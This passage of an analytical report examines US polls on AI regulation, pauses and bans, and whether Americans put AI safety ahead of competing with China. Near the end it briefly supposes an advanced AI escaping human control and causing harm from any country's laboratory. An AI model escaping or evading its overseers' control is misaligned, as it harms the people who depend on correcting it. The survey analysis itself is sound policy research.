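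*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute report, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. It was highest when the alternative was no regulation at all, and lowest when the question simply asked whether respondents supported or opposed national-security testing of the most capable models. Respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%, and required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute regards this as proof that support survives changes of wording, and it is right that a majority favored oversight in every version. But support differed by 19 points between wordings within this one survey, so a ten-point gap between two polls by different firms is weak evidence of a difference in opinion.

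Two questions about local data centres in the same survey are more instructive. Both offered an identically worded ban. When the only alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safety, security and transparency requirements and some protection for jobs, 38% chose it. Many voters had used the ban to reject the unregulated option, so the drop does not reflect a change of mind about data centres.

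Something similar may be true of the choice between safety and speed. Gallup, Fox and the AI Policy Institute mostly offered a fast option without safeguards, which a large majority rejected. None offered a fast option with safeguards, so a voter who wants America to race hard under strict testing has to choose "careful", as does a voter who wants to slow everything down.

The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection. But in the question where standards won by 78% to 8%, the alternative, as the report describes it, placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The report gives stronger objections in its opening summary of what sceptics of regulation believe, including that premature rules would forfeit gains in medicine and cede strategic ground to China. A question saying that strict standards might cause the US to lose its lead would have tested whether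 Americans put safe AI ahead of beating China, and Rasmussen's 43% to 33% is a reasonable guess at the result.

### Question order and sponsors

Fox asked its trade-off question at the end of its series on AI. Earlier in the interview, voters had rated how much AI and nine other issues worried them. Just before the trade-off question, they were asked whether AI would increase income inequality and then whom they trusted to regulate it. None of these AI questions mentioned China, so voters had spent some minutes thinking about harm and regulation before the trade-off question introduced China in one sentence.

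This probably helped the careful option. The method perhaps helped too, since 746 of the 1,001 voters spoke to a live interviewer, and "careful" is the more respectable answer to give a stranger. Only 1% said they did not know, compared with 11% in Gallup's poll and 23% in Rasmussen's, so Fox's 80% includes many people whom another pollster would have recorded as undecided. Fox warns that wording and order can influence results, but it did not test for these effects by asking half its sample in a different order. Still, care led by 61 points, and an order effect would have to be extraordinarily large to produce most of that lead.

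When the question is simple, a poll's sponsor seems to affect the results less than one might fear. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October 2026 that 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university institute, got similar results from a separate sample, in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Neither question mentioned any downside to regulation, so the results show what people want when they aren't asked to consider drawbacks.

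Sponsors have more freedom in choosing which results to compare. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign reached that finding by comparing the popularity of two separate opinions. Many respondents presumably held both, but the headline reads as if they had been asked to choose between them.

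A few advocates claim much more than the polls show. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer campaign group, told lawmakers in an April memo that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" and support aggressive regulation or prohibition. The memo cites Gallup's finding that 97% of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules. But Gallup let respondents say whose rules they meant, and 53% wanted companies to write shared rules together, while 16% thought each company should be free to write its own. Agreeing that some rules should exist, possibly written by companies, does not imply support for prohibition. In the same survey, 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with overwhelming opposition to developing it.

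### A reminder about China, and what it can prove

Polling people before and after mentioning the rivalry with China is a better way to find out whether it changes minds. America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", did this. Its summary gives no field dates or sample size, but the poll is probably at least two years old, because the summary refers to the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights as a possible basis for future laws. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

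Both sides can cite this poll. After a single reminder of the Chinese threat, support for speed rose by 14 points, an increase of nearly three quarters. Among people with a preference, the share for limits fell from 78% to 60%, close to the 57% that Rasmussen found when he built the reminder into the question. Yet, as the project acknowledges, only a minority chose speed, and half the sample still wanted limits after the reminder. The project's statement that the threat "can soften support for restrictions" is fair.

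Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point net shift toward speed unless the sample was tiny. When the same people answer twice, only those who change their answer contribute to the error. If *a* is the share who moved to speed and *b* the share who moved away from it, the margin of error on the net change is 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents, that is about 2.2 points if everyone who changed their answer moved to speed (*a* = 14%, *b* = 0), and 3.5 points if many people moved in both directions (*a* = 24%, *b* = 10%).

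It is harder to say why they changed their answer. Respondents who hear a question, then a consideration, then the same question again can often guess which way the pollster expects them to move, and some move that way. Others stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would hide a real effect. A before-and-after design can't separate these pressures from the effect of the argument itself, because everyone received the same treatment.

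A control group would show how much of the change came from the reminder about China. Suppose a random half of the sample had answered the question twice with unrelated questions in between, and support for speed in that half had risen by 4 points. The reminder would then account for 10 of the 14 points. If support in the control group had not changed, the reminder would account for all 14. The project's summary does not report a control group.

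It is also unclear what respondents had in mind when they were asked the second time. The poll asked whether the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and 74% did not trust it to. If that question came before the repeated one, respondents were reacting to the idea of a rival that cheats as well as leads, which is a stronger prompt than the lead alone.

The project asked which was the greater risk to American safety, and 43% chose the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI over rapid development at home. Only 33% then wanted to develop AI as fast as possible, even after the reminder. So at least one in ten respondents considered a Chinese lead the greater danger but did not choose the fastest development. Perhaps they doubted that racing would prevent a Chinese lead, or wanted to prevent it by other means, such as restricting China's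 access to chips.

Outside a survey, voters usually hear the warning about China along with a rebuttal. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested replies to an argument for building more data centres, partly to "stay competitive with countries like China". A reply that accepted the building but asked for protection for consumers and the environment, with technology companies paying their fair share, came out 44 points ahead. Another, which called for slowing or stopping construction because data centres drain energy, raise costs and enrich billionaires, came out 4 points ahead.

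The China argument was the same in both tests, so the 40-point difference came from the critics' replies. People readily side with a critic who says "build, but properly", but divide about evenly when the critic says "build less". The test was about data centres, a local and fairly concrete issue, rather than safety rules for AI models. But the result closely matches the AI Policy Institute's data-centre questions, and it suggests that the 80% in the Gallup and Fox polls mostly want somebody to impose conditions. There is much less evidence that they want less AI, or would accept a Chinese lead as a consequence.

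### How firmly people hold the preference

Voters may prefer safety to speed but not care enough to reward a politician who agrees. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. In Fox's December survey, 63% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023, but AI ranked eighth among ten issues on this measure, well behind prices and healthcare.

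Opinions that people seldom act on are usually easier to shift, which may partly explain why one reminder about China moved opinion by 14 points. Opinion would also be easier to shift toward caution. In Navigator's polling, support for more regulation was 66% in October, up six points from the previous December. In Rasmussen's polls, voters who thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America outnumbered those who thought they were bad by 20 points in July 2025, but the two groups were level by March 2026. Both changes make it more likely that caution would do better today than it did in the older trade-off polls.

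Neither of the two newest polls, from AP-NORC and Navigator, reported a question that made people choose between rules and a lead over China. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) presents a second wave of the Gallup survey, with 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its summary focuses on AI use, trust and training and gives no new figure for the question that produced the earlier 80%. Until a pollster repeats a trade-off question with the same wording, it will be hard to tell whether different results reflect a change in how Americans weigh safety against China or a change in the question.

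## The view that Americans want both competition and cooperation with China

On a third reading, most Americans distrust China's government and want the United States to lead, but they also want the two countries to work together against dangers that would hurt both. On this reading, they have never accepted that they must rank beating China against making AI safe, as the first two readings assume. In *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach*, Collitt, Jao and Tsai quote a leader of the Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, as saying that the two countries "can be competitors without becoming adversaries".

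Someone with the mixed view of AI would probably answer this way, because they would want an agreement that made a shared disaster less likely unless it gave up much of the U.S. lead.

### The 2018 experiment

The oldest and most careful evidence for this view comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*. YouGov carried out the survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI between 6 and 14 June 2018, drawing respondents from its opt-in panel and matching them to census data on sex, age, race and education. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which guards against running many analyses and reporting only those with notable results.

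Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned respondents to four groups. The control group read nothing more, and each of the other three read a short article.

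The nationalist article reported that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project. The war-risk article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they did not fully understand, and that accidents could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity article repeated this warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but, with proper management, could also serve "the good of the world".

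Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). The investment statement was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The cooperation statement was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some American advantages. Its examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards. The table gives the results. Its average scores are calculated from the published percentages and exclude people who answered "I don't know".

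| What the group read | Respondents | Agree: invest more in military AI | Average score | Agree: cooperate with China | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 510 | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist article | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War-risk article | 493 | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common-humanity article | 492 | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

About half of each group agreed with each statement, and no more than a fifth disagreed with either. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so respondents' views on military investment were almost no help in predicting their views on cooperation. If people had seen the two policies as rivals, the correlation would have been close to −1. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that many respondents did not think the two policies were mutually exclusive.

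They also write that 29% of the people who wanted cooperation wanted more military investment. That figure conflicts with the correlation. Nearly half of the whole sample wanted more investment, so if only 29% of those who wanted cooperation did, the two answers would have been strongly negatively correlated. The 29% fits much better as the share of respondents who agreed with both statements. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56% agreed with each statement, so about 31% (0.56 × 0.56) would agree with both if the answers were unrelated. If 29% is the share who agreed with both, about half of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more investment.

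The corrected figure partly supports the third reading. As that reading predicts, supporters of cooperation favored military AI about as much as everyone else did. But only about three in ten people endorsed both policies, so the experiment doesn't show that a majority of Americans wanted both.

A correlation near zero can also come from careless answers. People who agree with almost any statement push the correlation up, and people who click at random push it towards zero. Zhang and Dafoe found signs of inattention elsewhere in the survey. People who finished unusually quickly or slowly were more likely to miss obvious answers, such as that industrial robots are an example of robotics. Some respondents may therefore have seen a conflict between the two policies that the average doesn't show.

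### What the war-risk article changed

Only the war-risk article had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with the investment statement "by 27%", but the share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, from 49% to 46%. The average score, on a scale from −2 to +2, fell from 0.62 to 0.43. That is a 31% drop, so the 27% is probably also a proportional fall in the average, calculated slightly differently. The researchers published their effect estimates as a chart, without a table that would confirm this.

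A percentage fall means little when the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen 5%, from 3.62 to 3.43. In their own summary, they write that the article "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

Even the slight decrease is uncertain. Going by the published percentages, the margin of error on the 0.19 difference is about 0.16, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.35. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, testing the effect of three articles on responses to two statements. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level would still be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%).

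The common-humanity article adds to the doubt. It contained the same warning as the war-risk article and differed only in its closing quotation, so either the quotation or chance explains the different results. Musk's quotation about world war may have frightened people, and Hawking's hopeful one may have calmed them. But the difference between two quotations in one survey is too little evidence to base a campaign on.

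The nationalist article didn't increase support for racing either. Support for military investment was slightly lower among people who read it than in the control group. But all four groups had already read about the arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of an additional article and can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race.

### Which problems the two countries could work on

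In a separate question, Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the United States and China *could* be to cooperate on particular AI problems. Each respondent rated three of five problems, chosen at random, by picking a range of probabilities. The highest average was 48%, for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The lowest was 40%, for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties. The researchers attributed this low figure to the countries' different positions on human rights. The remaining figures in the table come from the published percentages.

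| Problem | Average likelihood of cooperation | Say 60% or more | Say less than 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI aligned with human values | 48% | 28% | 32% |
| Preventing AI cyberattacks | 45% | 25% | 37% |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 43% | 23% | 37% |
| Supporting people who lose jobs to automation | 40% | 19% | 44% |
| Preventing abusive AI surveillance | 40% | 18% | 45% |

The average estimate of the chance of cooperation was 48%, but on every problem more people thought cooperation unlikely than likely. Roughly a quarter chose the middle range of 40% to 60%, which people often choose when they have no idea. Zhang and Dafoe say that Americans saw "some potential" for cooperation, and the figures don't support a much stronger claim.

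These answers measure what people expect rather than what they want. About half the sample wanted the United States to work hard to cooperate with China, but far fewer expected cooperation to succeed on any given problem. Someone who wants cooperation but doubts it will work has a good reason to support military investment as insurance, which may be one way people come to hold both opinions. Three quarters of those asked also said it was somewhat or very important for governments and companies to manage the arms race carefully.

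### Cooperation with China in general

American attitudes toward China soured after 2018 and have since partly recovered. In the Chicago Council's July 2025 survey, 53% preferred friendly cooperation with China, the first majority to do so since 2019, and 44% wanted to limit the growth of its power. Half called China's development as a world power a critical threat, down from 58% in 2023.

That question made people pick one side, but the Council's other results suggest that many would have picked both if they could. In the same survey, 68% supported a ban on selling sensitive high-tech products to China, so at least 21% of adults (53 + 68 − 100) wanted both friendly cooperation and a technology ban. Only 43% called working with China on common concerns a very important goal, fewer than said the same of keeping the technological edge or avoiding a military conflict. *Chinese Public Wants a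 Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that most respondents in China chose a mix of cooperation and containment as policy towards Washington.

In June 2025, the Committee of 100 and NORC asked more than 2,000 adults a softer question, and 59% said the American government should work more closely with China's on diplomatic issues and on policies that affect both countries. The Committee exists partly to promote good relations with China, so it probably hoped for this result. Mark Magnier (2026), of the South China Morning Post, notes that the interviews took place shortly after Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs, so some respondents may have been objecting to them.

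Collitt and her colleagues also tested the effect of wording by giving respondents an invented news article that blamed intellectual property theft on either "China" or "the Chinese government". Among those who read about the Chinese government, 28% had a very favourable opinion of legal immigrants from China, compared with 14% of those who read about China. The experiment did not directly measure views on cooperation between governments. But pollsters differ in whether they call the rival "China", "China's government" or "the Chinese Communist Party", and the choice may well influence how people answer.

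Americans who want cooperation do not necessarily think China is harmless. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 78% said China wants to play a dominant role in the world. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran and world standing?*, reports that Americans largely see China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but also want to keep a strong trading relationship with it. People can see what they would lose if trade suffered, but it is less obvious what they think they would gain from cooperating on AI.

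### Cooperation with China on AI

The most direct recent evidence is a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 10 to 14 September 2026, just before the Washington summit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, and ReThink Media, a communications group, commissioned it. *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作* ("Eight in ten Americans favour US-China AI safety cooperation"), by 余 (Yu Donghui), reports that 79% thought working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served American national security, and 82% supported common safety rules with China to make it harder to create or modify dangerous pathogens.

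The same poll made respondents choose between working with China to reduce the risks of AI and winning the race as fast as possible, and 85% chose cooperation. In the 2018 control group, only 49% agreed with the cooperation statement, but the questions are not comparable. The 2026 option combined cooperation with China with managing AI's risks responsibly, so a voter who cared only about safety and did not want to deal with Beijing would probably have chosen it. The 2018 statement mentioned giving up American advantages, and YouGov let respondents answer "neither" or "I don't know", which more than a third did. Among people in the control group who took a side, about three quarters favoured cooperation.

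Another answer from the 2026 poll is stronger evidence for the third reading. Only 34% of voters said the United States should treat China as an opponent in AI development. Since 85% preferred cooperation on risk to a faster race, at least 19% of voters (34 + 85 − 100) held both views. That is more than half of those who saw China as an opponent.

Quinnipiac University found an even larger overlap later that month, though its questions were about competition with China and safety at home. Its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies"), 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China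 on AI, and 81% said safety should take priority over staying ahead in innovation. At least half of the respondents must have given both of these last two answers.

There is good evidence that most Americans want both competition and safety. The evidence that most want both competition and cooperation with China is weaker, because people can want safe AI without wanting to negotiate with Beijing for it. Swartz, too, found voters in the Change Research survey who cared about both the lead in AI and rules for it, but the survey was about American rules.

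### Cooperation with allies

Support for international cooperation on AI often means support for cooperation with friendly countries. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies and 14% on its own, according to Vigers and Lall. None of these options allowed respondents to choose working with China.

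Of the 61% in Gallup's poll who wanted partners, some probably wanted shared safety rules and others probably wanted a stronger team against China. Like the second group, most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll wanted allies to help, in their case by having Washington press them to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. An alliance against China is a form of competition, so advocates who cite Gallup's figure as support for a US-China agreement are reading too much into it.

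### Whether supporting both costs anything

Sceptics can reply that people support both competition and cooperation because neither answer requires them to give anything up. If so, support for cooperation should shrink as pollsters make its trade-offs clearer, and to some extent it does.

In a Committee of 100 survey that mentioned no tradeoff, 59% agreed with working more closely with China. A month later, the Chicago Council asked people to choose between cooperating with China and limiting its power, and 53% chose cooperation. Republican support differed far more than these totals did, at 63% in the first survey and 33% in the second. Many Republicans apparently want more diplomacy with Beijing unless it conflicts with containing China. Democratic support was almost identical in the two surveys, at 65% and 66%, so it doesn't seem to depend on avoiding that tradeoff. Support among independents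 was higher in the second survey, at 56% compared with 39%. The tradeoff can hardly explain that increase, so detailed comparisons between the two surveys call for caution.

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 question about cooperation mentioned a sacrifice but described it vaguely. Giving up "some of the U.S.'s advantages" could mean sharing a safety technique or losing a military edge. Respondents could also accept that sacrifice and, on the other question, support spending more to stay ahead. Zhang and Dafoe thought campaigners would have to explain the trade-off, and suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces or videos arguing that military investment makes cooperation less likely. The war-risk article did not make that argument. People who read it were slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives (a correlation of −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group), but the difference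 could easily be due to chance.

Americans divide when competition and cooperation conflict, and support for cooperation is weakest when it could mean losing the American lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were nevertheless split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. The Reagan Institute found a similar division over easing technology controls in return for Chinese minerals and farm purchases.

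People can consistently support both competition and cooperation, because the goals do not always conflict. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and both went on building them. A channel for reporting AI incidents, which Trump and Xi agreed to set up, would reduce the American lead very little. Common safety standards would reduce it more if they slowed American companies more than Chinese ones. Joint work between laboratories, which the 2018 statement also mentioned, could reduce it the most, because it might give China techniques that American companies would rather keep. If a poll asks about "cooperation" without saying which kind, people who disagree about the details will give the same answer.

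Politico's question also described a risk to the US lead that a US-China agreement might avoid, since neither country need fall behind if both slow down. Respondents who refused to risk the lead were therefore not necessarily refusing to cooperate with China, and some might accept a slowdown that bound both countries.

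## Whether support for a pause depends on China pausing too

Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans about slowing or stopping AI development, and supporters have usually outnumbered opponents. Pollsters rarely specify whether China would stop too, so the results don't show whether supporters accept the risk of a Chinese lead.

No published American poll appears to have compared support for the same pause with and without China's participation, so any estimate of how much that participation matters has to come from polls designed for other purposes.

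### Slowdowns, pauses and bans

A slowdown, a pause and a ban differ in what stops and in when work can start again. The table also shows what the United States would lose under each if it acted alone, using a hypothetical example in which it is eight months ahead and China continues at its usual speed.

| Policy | What it does | When it ends | Cost to the eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Companies keep building at a lower pace | When the government lifts it | Six months, for a year at half speed |
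| Temporary pause | Companies stop some work, usually on the most powerful models | On a set date, or once rules exist | Six months, for a six-month pause |
| Conditional ban | Nobody may build systems above a certain capability | When research proves them safe | All of it, if the proof takes eight months or more |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may ever build such systems | Never | All of it |

In the mutual version of each policy, China accepts the same limit, and the lead stays at eight months if both countries comply. America would lose less of its lead by acting alone if Chinese laboratories learn much from American models, because a pause in America would then slow China too. Either way, China's behaviour should matter less to someone judging a six-month pause than to someone judging an indefinite ban.

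Real proposals do not always specify whether a pause would depend on China pausing too. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes a public statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The quoted text does not mention any country.

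In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combines several of these policies. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, pause "advanced" AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere. As described, the ban would be unilateral at first and become mutual only if the agreements succeeded. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly enough to include a system that merely matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks.

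### The pause polls of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the first polls followed. YouGov asked about a pause several times that spring, and Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, ran its own poll with a more neutral question. Most of the figures below come from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024.

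| Poll, 2023 | What respondents judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | A ban on new AI research | 24% | 48% |
| YouGov, early April | A six-month pause, after a message in its favor | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, mid-April | A six-month pause | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | A pause, after hearing from both sides | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov, June | A six-month pause | 56% | 20% |
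| AI Policy Institute, July | A legally enforced pause on advanced research | 49% | 25% |

Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than the 58% to 61% it cited from YouGov, and thought its more neutral wording might explain the gap. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one YouGov question mentioned more than 1,000, and it added a short account of the opposing view. But one of the YouGov questions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% for a pause and 21% against, so something else probably contributed. The source of the respondents may have mattered, since Rethink Priorities recruited its 2,444 adults from Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants.

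Every version of the pause had at least about twice as many supporters as opponents, but opponents of the ban on research outnumbered supporters two to one. Public First's proposal would have stopped all new work on AI, a much wider ban than any that pollsters have tested since.

Support was also lower for a legally enforced pause than for slowing AI down, at 49% versus 72% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 survey. At least 23% of voters therefore wanted AI to slow down but did not support the pause.

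Rethink Priorities also found that support for a pause was higher among people who worried more about AI or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Rethink Priorities did not measure attitudes to China, so its results can't show whether fear of a Chinese lead reduced support.

### Support since 2025

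More recent polls have asked about systems that do not exist yet, and support has been somewhat higher. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed that summer favored pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", while 16% were against and 17% were not sure. Congress could end such a pause by passing a law, so it is much milder than a ban that lasts until research proves the systems safe.

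In a survey of 2,000 adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). On a separate question about "superhuman" AI, 64% said either that nobody should build it before proving it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute's slides with fuller results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% chose "never", so about a third of adults wanted only a conditional ban.

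The institute campaigns for such limits, but some results in its slides complicate its case. Respondents rated several approaches to AI separately, and "regulation like software" was more popular than the immediate pause, which had 64% support. At least 28% of adults (64 + 64 − 100) must therefore have supported both. Halting a technology until it is safe is incompatible with regulating it like ordinary software, so these people were probably endorsing anything that sounded like oversight.

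The survey also asked about rivalry in general terms, and 59% said that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But 64% wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build it, so at least 23% held both views. The institute did not ask what respondents would want if another country went ahead.

In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it. The question combined the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so voters could not support only the pause. Later that month CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Those two wishes are hard to reconcile unless China slows down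 too.

### Complaints about the pace

Polls about the speed of AI development are also often cited in this debate. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. The sample was 1,549 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Like AP-NORC's question, this one was only about speed, not policy, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still reject a pause that China would not join.

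The pace question is useful for tracking opinion over time because pollsters have asked it in similar words since 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the earliest figures, and Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people in March 2026.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
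| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | none | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

The six-point drop between the two YouGov polls, taken three weeks apart, seems to come from a difference in how many people gave no opinion. YouGov's figures suggest that about 12% had no opinion in the later poll, while the answers in the earlier one add up to 100%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. AP-NORC's 64% in September is also within the range of the earlier 2026 polls. Discontent with the pace has grown since 2023, but changes of a few points between polls in 2026 mean little.

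### Why support for a ban reversed

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey gives the best evidence of how firm support for a ban is. Respondents chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. The three options were no regulation, mandatory standards requiring companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks such as bioweapons and loss of human control, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

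| Pair | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 46 points, but they preferred standards to the ban by 45 points. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, so chance cannot explain the reversal.

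If all respondents answered both questions, at most 21% chose the ban both times, so at least 42% (63 − 21) chose it over no regulation but not over standards. On those figures, at least two thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation were backing it as the better of two options they did not much like. This supports the institute's view that the 63% "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

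If Congress had to choose between a temporary ban and nothing, a large majority of these voters would apparently take the ban. But it would be a mistake to cite the 63% as the share of voters who want a temporary ban. The same caution applies to polls that offer a pause and no other way of making AI safer, as the Verasight poll did.

The same survey also gives reason to think the 21% is too low. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, which is in practice a conditional ban, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. Since 66% preferred standards to the ban, at least 48% of respondents (82 + 66 − 100) must have both agreed with this statement and preferred standards. They may have seen a difference between stopping everything more powerful than today's systems and stopping only AI smarter than humans,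 or they may have disliked the ban mainly because it was called a ban. Respondents also had no rival policy to choose when they judged the statement. Support for a conditional ban probably depends most on where the limit falls, which few polls specify.

None of the options, as the institute describes them, specified whether China would be under the same limit. Some voters may have preferred mandatory standards to a ban because standards would let American companies keep building and preserve more of the country's lead over China. The survey cannot distinguish those voters from people who simply thought a ban excessive.

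### The argument against pausing alone

There are practical grounds for President Trump's objection that China would gain from a slowdown. If American companies paused alone, Chinese companies could build the systems that the Americans had given up. The United States would then be weaker, and no safer from an AI that escaped control, because such a system could do as much harm from a laboratory in China as from one in California.

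A supporter can reply that a short pause uses up only part of a lead. In the eight-month example, a six-month pause leaves America two months ahead and gives regulators half a year. If American systems are the most advanced, they are also the most likely to become dangerous first, so pausing them removes the nearest danger even if China continues. This reply fails for a ban of unknown length, and it also depends on America having a lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that few Americans think it has one. Someone who thinks China is already ahead could conclude that there is little left to protect, or that a pause would make it impossible to catch up.

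In the Pew survey, 18% of men and 7% of women thought America was ahead. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, about one and a half times as many men as women opposed a pause. This could be because people who think America is ahead don't want to lose that lead, but men were also more optimistic about AI in general, which could explain their opposition by itself.

A voter could also reasonably want both a pause and export controls, because America gives up less by pausing if limits on chip sales slow China down.

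Others say China's conduct should not decide America's. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that she didn't see why the country couldn't be "more humane about it" instead of saying it had to do whatever China was doing. Someone who shares her view would prefer a mutual pause to a unilateral one, but could still support a pause if China refused.

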